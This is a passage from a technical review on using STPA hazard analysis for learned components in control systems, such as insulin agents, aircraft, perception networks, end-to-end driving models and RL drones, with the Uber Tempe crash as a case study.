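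In both cases, treating the learned model as a controller led the analysts to consider missing and badly timed commands as well as wrong ones. A test of the network's accuracy would not normally reveal what happens if it sends no command or falls out of sync with the rest of the aircraft. Treating the model as a controller also raises the question of who can overrule it and whether that person can tell when to do so. The aircraft analyses give better evidence on this question because they include people and devices with the authority to take control.

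Treating the model as the controller shows much less about how it came to behave as it does. Rismani and colleagues found no social or ethical risks among the unsafe control actions in the first insulin diagram. Yet the project was motivated partly by the fact that clinical trials often exclude people with other illnesses and people from minority groups, so standard doses may not suit them. The same problem could recur if the agent's training leaves these patients out. The second diagram includes this problem, as a training environment that is too narrow, but the first does not.

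Have Leash has a similar gap. The plan is to fly one network trained with the filter in place and another trained without it, but the tables don't distinguish between them. They also don't cover whether the first network might come to depend on the filter, or who decides that a retrained network is ready to fly. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* argues more generally that observing a model in operation isn't enough to fully understand failures rooted in its architecture, training or data.

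Drawing only the operation loop is a weakness that analysts can correct. *RL-STPA* (2026) reinterprets the steps of STPA for trained control policies. In *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process*, Senczyszyn (2025) reports that adding wind to an agent's training raised its success rate from 55% to 95%.

### Whether a network has a process model

The Have Leash network turns aircraft states directly into commands, and an engineer cannot point to a process model in it. Yet *A Systematic and Semi-Automatic Safety-Based Test Case Generation Approach* (2016) states that every controller in the diagram must contain one. This could mean that STPA has nothing to examine in the network and that the analyst should not draw it as a controller.

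Hobbs and colleagues treat the process model as an optional part of a diagram and draw the network as a single box. They can do this partly because the filter has its own explicit model, which calculates how the aircraft would respond to a command, and an engineer can check that calculation. But the filter's model covers only collisions and airspace, and the insulin case has no filter.

More generally, an analyst using STPA needs to establish what a controller must know, and can do this without finding where the controller stores it. *A Systematic and Semi-Automatic Safety-Based Test Case Generation Approach* defines the variables of a process model as those that affect the safety of a control action. An analyst can work out these variables from the hazards and the controlled process, then check whether the network receives them.

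This check alone can sometimes prove that a network is inadequate. Suppose that two situations produce the same inputs, but no single command is safe in both. A network that calculates its command only from its current inputs must give the same command in both situations, so its command will be unsafe in at least one, however well its developers trained it.

For example, an insulin agent might receive only the current glucose reading. Suppose a patient has the same high reading on two evenings. On the first, a large dose given half an hour earlier is still taking effect, and on the second there has been no recent dose. The dose needed on the second evening could be dangerous on the first. The analyst can therefore require, without inspecting the agent's parameters, that it also receive a record of recent doses.

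The check can't prove that a network is adequate. An agent might receive the record of doses and ignore it. Developers can test for this by changing only the record and seeing whether the command changes. But they can test only some of the possible cases, and a failed test may not show why the agent failed. STPA calls for an explanation when a network receives correct information and still gives an unsafe command, but the Have Leash tables have only one scenario for this case.

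An example in Bowers and Thomas's presentation shows how much a process model can contribute when the analyst has one. The software of an uncrewed aircraft aborts a landing although there is too little fuel for another attempt. It infers from a sideways drift measured at altitude that the crosswind is too strong, and its rule is to abort immediately in a strong crosswind. The remote operator has a report that the wind on the ground is fine, so they expect the aircraft to land and do not order it to. This explanation suggests several specific changes, such as giving the software the ground wind measurement or changing the rule so that low fuel takes priority.

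The team assumed that the neural network in the XQ-58A could give any command, and did not look for explanations of this kind. This assumption requires no process model and is a sensible way to check safeguards. But it gives the analyst no basis for recommending a particular change to the network, because the analysis does not explain why the network would give one command rather than another.

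## The learned model as a sensor in the feedback path

Engineers who do not trust a neural network to fly or drive can use it only for perception and leave the decisions to written rules. Boeing's experimental system for steering aircraft along taxiways works this way. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes how a network called TaxiNet uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error. A separate controller steers by these two estimates, so TaxiNet belongs in the feedback path of the control structure.

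### How a perception error reaches the brakes

Suppose the neural network that processes a car's camera images fails to detect a stopped lorry. The braking software's process model then represents the road as empty, so the software follows its rule for an empty road and does not brake. As in the emergency-braking example, the unsafe control action belongs to the braking software, and the network's error is only its cause.

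Different perception errors lead to different unsafe control actions, as these invented examples show.

| Perception error | Content of the process model | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|---|
| Missed object: the network does not detect a stopped lorry | The road is clear | The software does not brake |
| False object: the network reports a shadow as a pedestrian | Someone is in the road | The software brakes hard on a clear road with another car close behind |
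| Unstable label: a cyclist's label keeps changing between "bicycle" and "vehicle" | A new object has just appeared, with no known speed | The software brakes too late while a cyclist is crossing |
| Delay: the object list arrives 0.3 seconds late | The pedestrian is still on the pavement | The software brakes too late while a pedestrian is crossing |
| Confident error outside the training data: the network gives an overturned lorry a high score as open road | The road is clear and the reading is reliable | The software neither brakes nor slows down as a precaution |

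Thomas's list of common causes of bad feedback covers most of these errors. It includes missing, incorrect, late and conflicting information, as well as dropouts and inaccurate measurements. The confident error is harder to place because the network's answer is incorrect, but the design may also lack any signal that the scene is unlike the training data. Thomas lists feedback missing from the design as a separate cause, and the remedies differ. Better training might correct this particular answer, while a warning signal could also help with other unfamiliar scenes.

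The consequences of a perception error also depend on whether a driver is watching the road. *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems’ Perception Capabilities* (2022) points out that drivers may do other things from Level 3 upward on the industry's 0-to-5 scale of automation. If such a car misidentifies the lane markings, it may leave its lane with nobody ready to correct it.

### Insufficient performance without a failure

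A network that misses a lorry in low sun is working as built, and an identical replacement would miss it too. The car industry has one standard, ISO 26262, for faults in electronics and software, and another, ISO 21448, for problems like this one. ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with the *safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF). It covers systems that work as built but perform too poorly in some situations, systems whose specifications have gaps, and foreseeable misuse.

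*Tailoring STPA for SOTIF* (Ahlbrecht, Salem and colleagues) illustrates the standard's main terms with an automated bus. The *triggering condition* is snow covering a kerb. The *functional insufficiency* is that the designers did not equip the bus to handle covered kerbs. Together these cause the *hazardous behaviour*, in which the bus leaves its lane and drives over the kerb. The hazard is that the bus comes too close to people, and it may injure anyone waiting at the stop.

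ISO 21448 recommends STPA as one way to find triggering conditions and functional insufficiencies, and gives an example in its appendix. Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2023), in *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse*, criticise this example for equating unsafe control actions with hazardous behaviour. They use "hazardous behaviour" for a movement of the vehicle and "unsafe control action" for an error between a controller and whatever it commands. They also criticise the example for listing causal factors without developing loss scenarios, which they think could limit analysts to insufficiencies they already know about.

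The dispute over terms affects what an analyst learns about perception. Ahlbrecht and colleagues accept the two terms as synonyms if the unsafe control action describes the whole vehicle. But a whole-vehicle action such as "the bus drives over the kerb" does not show whether the cameras, the planning software or the steering was responsible. To find that out, the analyst needs a diagram of the components inside the bus.

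### A bus, a drone and a driverless car

Published STPA studies differ in how much they examine the perception component itself. The most recent of the three discussed here is the late 2025 bus study by Ahlbrecht and colleagues, which covers U-Shift, a German Aerospace Center concept vehicle, at one bus stop in Braunschweig.

Before starting STPA, the team drew a graph of the conditions under which each manoeuvre is correct. U-Shift should stay in its lane and stop if a pedestrian is waiting at a valid bus stop. To determine whether someone is waiting, it has to consider the pedestrian's position and distance from the sign. The team then varied each part of the graph with keywords such as "not provided" and "too early". When they applied "not provided" to the fact that the bus stop is valid, they identified a case in which U-Shift stops where there is no valid stop and a following car runs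 into it.

In the fourth step, every loss scenario must include at least one triggering condition and one functional insufficiency. This rule is useful for perception because "the camera gave wrong data" no longer counts as a complete scenario. From the snow example, an analyst could derive a requirement that when snow covers the kerb, U-Shift must either locate the edge of the lane without seeing the kerb or stay out of service. Ahlbrecht and colleagues present the case as a simplified demonstration and do not claim that the approach scales to a whole vehicle.

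*Integrating Vision Systems and STPA for Robust Landing and Take-Off* (Banik, Kim and colleagues, 2024) analyses a drone that takes off and lands vertically. Its vision system uses a camera to find the landing pad by detecting an AprilTag, a printed square marker that resembles a simple QR code. In the control structure, a remote pilot sends the mission through a ground station to a guidance controller, which directs the autopilot that commands the motors. The vision system is part of the estimator, which estimates the drone's state from sensor readings.

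The vision system is therefore a sensor by its position in the control loop, but the team lists "landing pad position" as a control action alongside the motor commands and applies all four types of unsafe control action to it. This is surprising because Leveson and Thomas are among the co-authors, and their *Handbook* classes such information as feedback. Hobbs and colleagues made a similar choice in the formation-flight study.

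| Unsafe control action by the vision system | Loss scenario | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| It gives no position although the whole marker is visible | It has a wrong altitude, below the threshold it uses | A second altitude measurement, for example from an infrared beacon on the pad |
| It gives a position although the marker is out of sight | A neighbouring marker of a different size leads to a wrong position | Several markers, each with its own identity |
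| It gives positions in the wrong order | The detection software produces them out of order | Adjust the camera's image rate and resolution to avoid bottlenecks |
| It stops giving the position during landing | Something covers the marker, or the light is too poor | Several markers of different sizes |

The altitude scenario shows the advantage of not treating the vision system as a plain sensor. The system has a component that switches according to altitude, so it can withhold a correct position if an error elsewhere gives it the wrong altitude. An analyst who treated it as a plain sensor might have considered covered markers and bad light but not the wrong altitude.

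Some of the remedies are less convincing. One is to fly only in suitable light, but the limits have yet to be set. Another relies on the remote pilot to check for obstructions before take-off. Banik and colleagues leave testing to future work. They also don't specify the vision algorithm, so their scenarios would apply equally to software with handwritten rules.

Graubohm and colleagues model a driverless car with separate boxes for sensors, controllers, actuators and processes. The only hazard in their example is that the car does not keep an appropriate distance from pedestrians, either because it does not brake to a standstill for someone in its lane or because it leaves its lane towards someone nearby. They examine three control actions (the planned path, the control commands and a remote operator's commands) and find 14 unsafe control actions. All 14 belong to controllers, although a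 loss scenario may specify which sensor sent wrong data. Graubohm and colleagues then add a fifth step to the analysis to work out what in the surroundings could have caused the error.

*A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) lists an STPA-based method for deriving safety requirements for learned perception components. However, Ahlbrecht and colleagues cite critics who argue that STPA needs more detailed control structures and more guidance to cover the perception risks in ISO 21448.

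### Why 95% accuracy does not settle the hazard

A minimum accuracy requirement for a perception network doesn't capture whether errors occur in a row, which matters for safety. One missed frame rarely causes a crash, because the next frame usually corrects it. *The missing link* (2021) therefore defines a *hazardous misperception* as a sequence of errors that causes hazardous behaviour. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives an example in which a car approaches a stopped car. The tracking software keeps track of an object until the detector has missed it nine times in a row. Five more misses then lead to a crash, so the dangerous event is a run of 14 misses.

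How often such runs occur depends on whether the misses are independent. Suppose a detector misses 5% of frames. If the misses are independent, the probability of ten in a row is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in 10¹³.

Now suppose that some condition, such as low sun, affects a fraction q of all encounters with a stopped car. The miss rate is m in those encounters and r in the rest. The overall miss rate is still 5% if

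qm + (1 − q)r = 0.05

but the probability of n misses in a row is

P(n) = qmⁿ + (1 − q)rⁿ

The following table compares three detectors, all with an overall accuracy of 95%.

| How the misses occur | 10 in a row | 14 in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, in 5% of frames | 1 in 10¹³ | 1 in 1.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| In half of all frames in 5% of encounters, and in 2.6% of frames in the rest | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 330,000 |
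| In every frame in 1% of encounters, and in 4% of frames in the rest | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

Ten misses in a row are about 10¹¹ times as likely for the third detector as for the first. A longer tracker memory would help greatly with the first detector but not at all with the third.

Real detectors are unlikely to behave like the first one. Successive frames show almost the same scene, so whatever causes an error in one will often cause an error in the next. Rain and fog can last for a whole journey, and *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) notes that they can increase the errors of networks that estimate a car's position in its lane and its distance from the vehicle ahead.

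An accuracy figure also gives every miss the same weight. In the stopped-car example, a miss counts as hazardous only if the object is within a defined region of interest. A detector could therefore become more accurate overall but also more dangerous, if it detected more of the distant parked cars and missed more of the cars directly ahead.

Developers need a way to derive a numerical requirement for the network from the hazard. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) observes that a survey of methods for specifying such requirements does not address this step. In the stopped-car example, STPA would lead to a limit on consecutive missed detections in the car's path, under each condition that could spoil many frames. To check this limit, developers would have to count failed encounters as well as failed frames.

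The TaxiNet study directly calculates how likely the aircraft is to end up in an error state. It models the camera, the network and the aircraft together as a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one to another. But a Markov chain uses only the current state to predict the next one. If glare lasts for many frames, the state has to include the glare, or the calculation will treat related errors as independent.

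### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software did.

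| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Changes between vehicle and other | Changes between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path | Plans to steer around her |
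| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |

The system reported no sensor failure, and the radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. But the software never labelled her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her label, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was crossing. The NTSB adds that the design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

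The braking logic added a further one-second delay, which Uber had programmed because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. After the pause, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed if that could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it would slow the car gradually and alert the operator.

Whether prediction or braking mattered more depends on what one takes as given. If Uber's braking limits are taken as given, the prediction error seems to have been decisive. Uber limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and also limited how quickly it could build up, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach that level. A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that the car needed about 42 metres to stop within these limits, so it had to begin braking about 2.3 seconds before impact. At that point, the software predicted that the woman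 would travel along the next lane. Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the impact speed only from 63 to about 56 kilometres an hour.

But Uber had chosen those limits. The local police determined that the car could brake at about 9 metres per second squared on that road. At that rate it would have needed about 21 metres to stop, and it had about 22 left when the software recognised the emergency. Brakes take a moment to build up pressure, so the car might still have hit her, but at a much lower speed. Different braking logic could have made up for much of the perception error.

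A simulation by Volvo, which built the car, supports the same conclusion. Whenever Uber's system was driving, it switched off Volvo's own emergency braking. Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 simulated variations of the woman's movement and reduced the impact speed to below 16 kilometres an hour in the other three. However, the simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result.

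An analyst who drew the classifier as a sensor would probably look first at the unstable labels, and would then require the system to classify objects more reliably and to keep an object's history when its label changes. An analyst who concentrated on the braking software would notice that it had correct information for the last 1.2 seconds but still delayed braking, and would write a requirement about that delay. If the diagram included the operator, the analyst could also find that the software did not alert her when the delay began.

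The NTSB gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her. The contributing factors include Uber's inadequate risk assessment and ineffective oversight of operators. A diagram of only the sensors, software and brakes would miss these causes.

Hindsight makes these findings look more obvious than they were. Once we know the object was a pedestrian, each wrong label looks like a missed chance to brake. At the time, the software had a series of inconsistent readings, and Uber's concern about false alarms was reasonable. Its test cars had driven the same route about 50,000 times. An analyst can turn almost any known accident into a loss scenario, so explaining this crash with STPA afterwards does not show that STPA would have predicted it.

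The same caution applies to claims about repairs. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that its new software would have identified the woman correctly and started braking more than four seconds before impact. But its engineers knew about the crash when they changed the software. The claim provides little evidence of how the new version would handle a different unfamiliar case, or how often it would brake unnecessarily. However, the NTSB found that Uber had anticipated risks from the system's limitations before the crash and had not managed them adequately.

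### Checking and qualifying the estimate

Drawing the network as a sensor encourages an analyst to look for other ways to obtain the same information. One option is to add a second sensor, but this helps only if its errors have different causes from the first sensor's. Suppose a camera and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light, each miss an object in 5% of encounters. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the object in one encounter in 400. If the same fog causes all the misses, both miss it in one in 20. Adding a sensor can also create problems. Volvo and Uber considered their systems incompatible partly because the radars used the same frequencies, and partly because the brake module had no way to choose between conflicting commands.

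A plausibility check needs no additional sensor. Relabelling an object from "vehicle" to "bicycle" can't move it several metres or stop it, so the software can keep tracking its position. After the crash, Uber changed its system to retain an object's tracking history when its label changes.

The braking software may also need a measure of how uncertain an estimate is. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* starts from a controller that would keep a system safe if perception were perfect. It then uses *perception contracts*, which set bounds on the real network's errors, to correct the network's output so that the system remains safe despite those errors.

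In a simplified, invented example, a network estimates that the next car is 40 metres away. If the error in fog is at most 10 metres, the correction could pass on a distance of 30 metres, and the unchanged braking software would keep a safe gap. But a bound that developers measured in light fog may be too small in dense fog, and the software would then use a wrong distance as if it were guaranteed to be safe. A bound wide enough for the worst conditions may also be unsafe, because it may make the car brake so often that it endangers the traffic behind it.

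### When a label amounts to a decision

Treating a perception component as a sensor can hide the decisions it makes in practice. Uber's system treated any object labelled "other" as stationary and ignored it as a possible obstacle unless it was directly in the car's path. Engineers had written that rule, but the classifier determined when it applied. On a diagram, the label would look like a description of the road, but it could also remove a moving person from the objects the car had to avoid.

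A detection threshold can have the same effect. If a network passes on only objects with a score above 0.5, the braking software never receives the detection of a pedestrian with a score of 0.4. The software therefore can't weigh the risk of hitting a possible pedestrian against the drawbacks of braking, and whoever set the threshold has already made that choice for every such case.

Analysts can look for these hidden decisions without changing the diagram. For each label, including no detection, they can list what the braking software will no longer do once it receives that label. For "other" in Uber's system, the list would have included predicting that the object would move into the car's lane. Analysts can also apply the four types of unsafe control action to the network's output, as Banik and colleagues did for the landing pad's position. In *AV-SLAF*, Lyu, Kou and colleagues go further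 by combining STPA with cause trees and a model of the algorithm's internal workings.

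## End-to-end models that sense and decide in one component

A perception network passes a label or a distance to other software, which decides how to respond. An *end-to-end* model does both jobs in a single network, which takes in camera images and other readings and outputs driving commands or a path for the car to follow. Developers train the whole network together. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Wayve trains one network for the whole driving task, and Tesla scrapped its older code for an end-to-end design. Tesla's head of AI said the company had earlier preferred separate modules because "it was so much easier to debug".

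*UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of end-to-end model. In a *monolithic* model, one network handles everything from sensor input to actuator output. A *modular* model has separate parts for tasks such as perception and planning, with explicit interfaces between them, but developers train the parts jointly.

### Causes that fall into one box

With separate components, the control loop contains an estimate, x̂ = f(y), and a command, u = g(x̂). A monolithic model goes straight from the readings to the command:

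u = F(y; θ)

The end-to-end model F has no defined point where the estimate ends and the decision begins. If the network's layers form a single chain, an analyst could treat the output of any layer as the state estimate x̂, and there may be no right choice.

In the following invented example, a car does not brake for a stopped lorry.

| Cause | Place in the loop with separate components | Place with one network |
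|---|---|---|
| Mud covers the camera | Feedback | Feedback |
| The detector misses the lorry in low sun | Feedback | Network |
| The tracking software predicts that the lorry will drive off | Process model | Network |
| The braking rule gives too much weight to avoiding needless stops | Control algorithm | Network |
| The command does not reach the brakes | Control path | Control path |

The three middle causes need different remedies, but with one network they all fall in the same box. Thomas's formal scenarios have the same problem, because they depend on whether the controller's information was correct. An end-to-end model receives raw images, which are correct unless something is wrong with the camera. Almost every perception error therefore counts as an unsafe decision on correct information, so the classification no longer helps the analyst find the cause.

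End-to-end models also leave accident investigators with less evidence. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB could list the changing labels and predicted paths that Uber's software had assigned to the pedestrian, because the software produced them in separate steps. An end-to-end network would have left only the images and the driving commands, unless its developers had added other outputs.

### What the boxes can correspond to

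An analyst can draw an end-to-end model in at least four ways.

| Option | What a box corresponds to |
|---|---|
| Keep one box | The whole network |
| Split by function | A job, such as perception, which may not have its own part of the network |
| Split by time | A stretch of the mission, during which the whole network runs |
| Split by block or layer | A part of the network, which may not have a job of its own |

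Drawing the network as a single box is the only option certain to match the system. The network has real inputs and outputs, and the four types of unsafe control action apply to its commands as usual. Developers can then test when the outputs become dangerous. *When and How Severely* (2026) does this for *vision-language-action* (VLA) models, which take in images and text and produce text and a planned path. It argues that a single limit on sensor noise would be needlessly strict in four of six driving scenarios. It also sorts the resulting path changes by severity, because two disturbances with the same average error can differ in how often they cause a severe change.

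*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) also treats the model as a single component. It applies the car industry's standard hazard analysis, rather than STPA, to SimLingo, a VLA model that drives in a simulator and accepts spoken-style instructions. The analysis lists five functions, such as reaching the destination and rejecting dangerous instructions, and nine driving situations, such as overtaking and reversing. It shows that the car could reverse at a user's instruction although someone is behind it, a hazard that could easily be missed in a diagram of the network's interior. In STPA terms, the user is a controller above the model, and the model needs a way to reject the user's instructions.

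As in the XQ-58A analysis, representing the network as a single box gives analysts little basis for deciding what to change about it.

Kou and colleagues want to recover those reasons with a functional split. They object that a single black-box controller hides interactions between a model's modules. Their case is a system that drives a car on motorways, and they draw separate boxes for perception, navigation, and prediction and planning. One of their 14 published unsafe control actions is that the prediction and planning module, as trained, misjudges other drivers' intentions to change lanes. They give four loss scenarios:

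- the training data contain too few complex lane changes
- the module is too simple to pick up early signs of a lane change
- information from another module arrives late
- the loss function, which is the score that training minimises, gives lane changes too little weight

An analyst who drew the model as one box would have no prompt to consider the late information, which here leads to a requirement for faster exchange between modules. But the split into three boxes works because Kou and colleagues chose a model with separate modules. In a monolithic model, the same boxes would not correspond to parts that an engineer could test or replace.

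Even in Kou and colleagues' own case, the inner boxes add fairly little. The four entries about the model's interior all concern training problems, such as poor detection of small debris, and none describes a signal that one module sends to another during a drive. Kou and colleagues also claim that a conventional STPA would have missed most of their entries, but did not carry one out for comparison.

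In *HySAFE-AI* (2025), Pitale, Frtunikj and colleagues at Nvidia note that a fault tree would normally show an end-to-end model as a single node. They combined parts of two published models into a reference design with seven components. They then applied failure modes and effects analysis, which lists the ways each component could fail and scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection.

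Two failures tie for the highest product of the three scores, 9 × 7 × 4 = 252. In one, a block that removes noise from the network's internal representation of the scene produces pedestrians who aren't there, because engineers have reduced the block's numerical precision to save memory. In the other, the block that relates successive moments wrongly predicts how other road users will move in a snowstorm or dust storm.

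These blocks are real components that an engineer can change, for instance by restoring the precision of one. But apart from the path planner, few perform a function that a driver would recognise. They exchange long lists of numbers in which no entry is labelled "pedestrian", so it is hard to tell which block introduced a pedestrian who isn't there. The scores are also based on expert judgement, not experiments. DeepSTPA analyses the model in finer detail, down to individual layers.

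Instead of bringing boxes to the network, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, look for them inside it. They train a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites the first network's internal activity a as a combination of many possible features:

a ≈ Dz

Each column of D is one feature, and z gives each feature's strength. Only a few features are active at a time. To work out what a feature stands for, they look at the driving scenes that activate it most strongly. They then set the feature to its average value and measure how much the model's scores for candidate paths change. They report that suppressing features linked to errors improved collision avoidance and compliance with traffic lights, without retraining the model.

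This method comes closer than the others discussed here to finding a process model. Motzkus and Bernhard check, for example, whether any feature tracks the car's own speed. An analyst could do the same for every variable relevant to the hazards, such as the distance to the car ahead. If a feature tracks that distance and changing that feature alone alters the path, the model probably uses the distance. If no such feature is found, the autoencoder may have failed to extract it.

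### RL-STPA and the phases of a drone flight

*RL-STPA*, by Steven Senczyszyn of Michigan Technological University and colleagues, treats the network as a single component and divides its mission into consecutive phases. In the case study, a simulated drone with lidar, GPS and motion sensors delivers a package in a forest. The drone must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles, fly no faster than 15 metres per second, and deliver the package within 0.5 metres of the target. The team used reinforcement learning to train one network for the whole flight over 20 million time steps.

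They then studied successful flights and divided the mission into three phases: take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. They report results only for obstacle avoidance, which they treat as a control action with four unsafe forms.

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent does not avoid an obstacle as it approaches | The drone comes too close to an obstacle |
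| Given | The agent performs avoidance when there is no obstacle | The drone does not recover from an excessive manoeuvre |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The agent starts avoidance too late | The drone comes too close to an obstacle |
| Stopped too soon or held too long | The agent's avoidance is too weak | The drone comes too close to an obstacle |

The last entry is in the wrong row because it concerns strength, which Leveson and Thomas put under "given", not duration. As a result, no entry covers an agent that turns back to its course while still beside the tree.

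In each test, the drone started at a fixed distance from the obstacle and had to reach a target on the other side. The team flew 20 tests in each condition.

| Obstacle | Wind, metres per second | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One tree | 0 | 100% |
| One tree | 2.25 | 100% |
| One tree | 4.5 | 95% |
| One tree | 9 | 55% |
| One tree | 18 | 40% |
| Three trees | 0 | 90% |

The fall from 20 successes in still air to 11 in a wind of 9 metres per second is too large to be explained by chance. Smaller differences, such as the two fewer successes with the cluster of three trees, are less certain. Even a perfect score leaves some doubt about reliability, because an agent that fails in 14% of flights still has about a one in 20 chance of completing 20 in a row.

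The success rate also misses a hazard. With one tree and no wind, every flight succeeded, but the drone still came within 0.25 metres of the tree. The team defines this breach as its first hazard, so the hazard occurred even in the easiest condition. The team still concludes that the agent is safe to deploy in conditions close to its training, with wind up to 4.5 metres per second. The success rates support that conclusion, but the hazard analysis does not.

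*RL-STPA* derives its loss scenarios from these test flights, and states that it finds them by experiment rather than by analysing the control structure. It traces most failures to avoidance that was too weak around the three trees and either too weak or too strong in the wind. This describes the failures and their conditions, but a loss scenario should also explain why they occur.

None of the agent's listed sensors measures wind, so the agent could only infer it from its own movement. A diagram of the agent's inputs would have drawn attention to this. The team instead blamed a lack of wind in training, and added training stages of 3 million time steps at each wind level and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. They do not report results after this retraining. Senczyszyn's separate figure of 95% for an agent trained with wind suggests that the diagnosis was at least partly right.

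Splitting the task into successive phases makes testing manageable but does not show how the phases interact. The same network runs in every phase, so no signal passes between phases for the analyst to examine. A test that starts at a fixed distance may also miss problems carried over from the previous phase, such as an unusually fast approach. Because all phases share the same parameters, retraining the network for one phase may change how it behaves in the others, so the procedure returns to the phases after each round of changes.

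### Whether "obstacle avoidance" is a control action

At each time step the network outputs one action, and the same small turn could avoid a tree, correct for wind or steer toward the target. The analysts supply the label "obstacle avoidance", and the network never issues a command by that name. *RL-STPA* acknowledges that individual control actions are "not necessarily specified" for a learned policy.

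If the drone turns slightly and still hits the tree, one analyst could record that it did not avoid the tree, and another that its avoidance was too weak. It is even harder to tell when the agent has performed avoidance with no obstacle present, because any turn in open air might count.

The label can be defended because STPA has always used abstractions of this kind. When a flight crew abandons a landing, an analyst can treat the pilots' many separate control movements as one action called "go around". *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) notes that analysts also look for errors in an operator's mental model, which they can do without locating that model physically.

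This defence holds if the label stands for something an outside observer can measure. "Obstacle avoidance" could mean that the drone stays at least 0.25 metres from any tree within 2 metres of its planned route. Whether or not the network contains an avoidance function, two analysts would then classify a flight the same way, developers could penalise breaches in training, and a separate filter could enforce the limit in flight.

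The defence fails when the analyst uses the label to locate a cause. "The avoidance function received the tree's position too late" assumes that the network contains a separate part with its own input, and it may not. A crew normally makes a recognisable decision to go around and follows a written procedure, so an analyst can ask at which step something went wrong. The drone's flight has no known counterpart to that decision. *RL-STPA* suggests grouping moments when the network's internal activity is similar, which could give the labels some basis in the network, but the case study uses only the phases of the flight.

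### Intermediate outputs in driving models

Many driving models put out more than a path. Some also list the objects and lanes they detect, and some VLA models write out their reasoning before they plan. An output like this looks like the missing estimate x̂. But it marks a real boundary only if the images affect the command through x̂ alone, so that u = g(x̂). Often they also have another route:

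u = g(x̂, e(y))

Here e(y) is the other information from the images that reaches the decision. If e(y) has most of the influence, the command can be unsafe even when x̂ is correct, and correcting a wrong x̂ may not make the command safe.

One way to find out is to change x̂ while keeping the images the same. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) altered the written reasoning of four VLA models and measured how far the planned path moved. To remove the effect of wording alone, they subtracted the movement caused by a paraphrase that kept the meaning. For comparison, they also blanked the camera input.

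Changing the meaning of the reasoning had the largest relative effect in Alpamayo-1.5, where it moved the path 19.46% as far as blanking the cameras did. In two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, the presence of text mattered more than its meaning. Deleting the text or replacing it with meaningless filler had an average effect of 15.65%, compared with 3.26% for changing its meaning.

A model's stated reasoning can agree with its path without causing it. On one dataset, AutoVLA's path went to the stated side in 187 of the 202 scenes in which its text specified left or right, although changing the text had little effect on the path. The text and the path probably agree because both depend on the same images. Alpamayo-1.5's path went to the stated side in only 71 of 155 scenes, which is no better than chance. This figure may understate the agreement, because Manalu and colleagues judged direction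 by where the path ended. A car that moves slightly left on a road that bends right can still end up on the right.

Other studies also found a weak link between a model's reasoning and its planning. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) found that training driving models without written reasoning changed their planning scores only slightly, while removing information about the car's own motion and route lowered the scores a great deal. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on questions about what causes a car to act as it does in real traffic scenes. Across models, the accuracy of the answers did not correlate with the accuracy of the planned paths, though with so few models only a strong correlation would have shown up. An analyst should therefore not treat a model's written reasoning as its process model unless tests on that particular model support this.

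Lists of detected objects are more promising as feedback for a separate controller. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that the public evidence for the safety of end-to-end driving consists mostly of benchmark results, and expects practical systems to need monitors or limits around the learned planner. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) gets the road information such monitors need from TransFuser++, an end-to-end model that outputs obstacle detections and lane estimates even though it was not designed for modular connections.

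*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) places a guard between an unchanged driving model and the car's controls. The guard combines throttle τ and brake β into one number, u = τ − β, so every rule about speed or following distance becomes an upper limit on u. Like the filter in *Have Leash*, it replaces a command that breaks a rule with the closest permitted one.

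The boundary between sensing and deciding is real for the guard, because engineers wrote its rules and can work out what it will do with any list of objects. But the list comes from the same network that the guard is supposed to check. If the network misses a pedestrian, it may plan a path through them, and the guard can't apply its rules to a pedestrian who isn't on the list.

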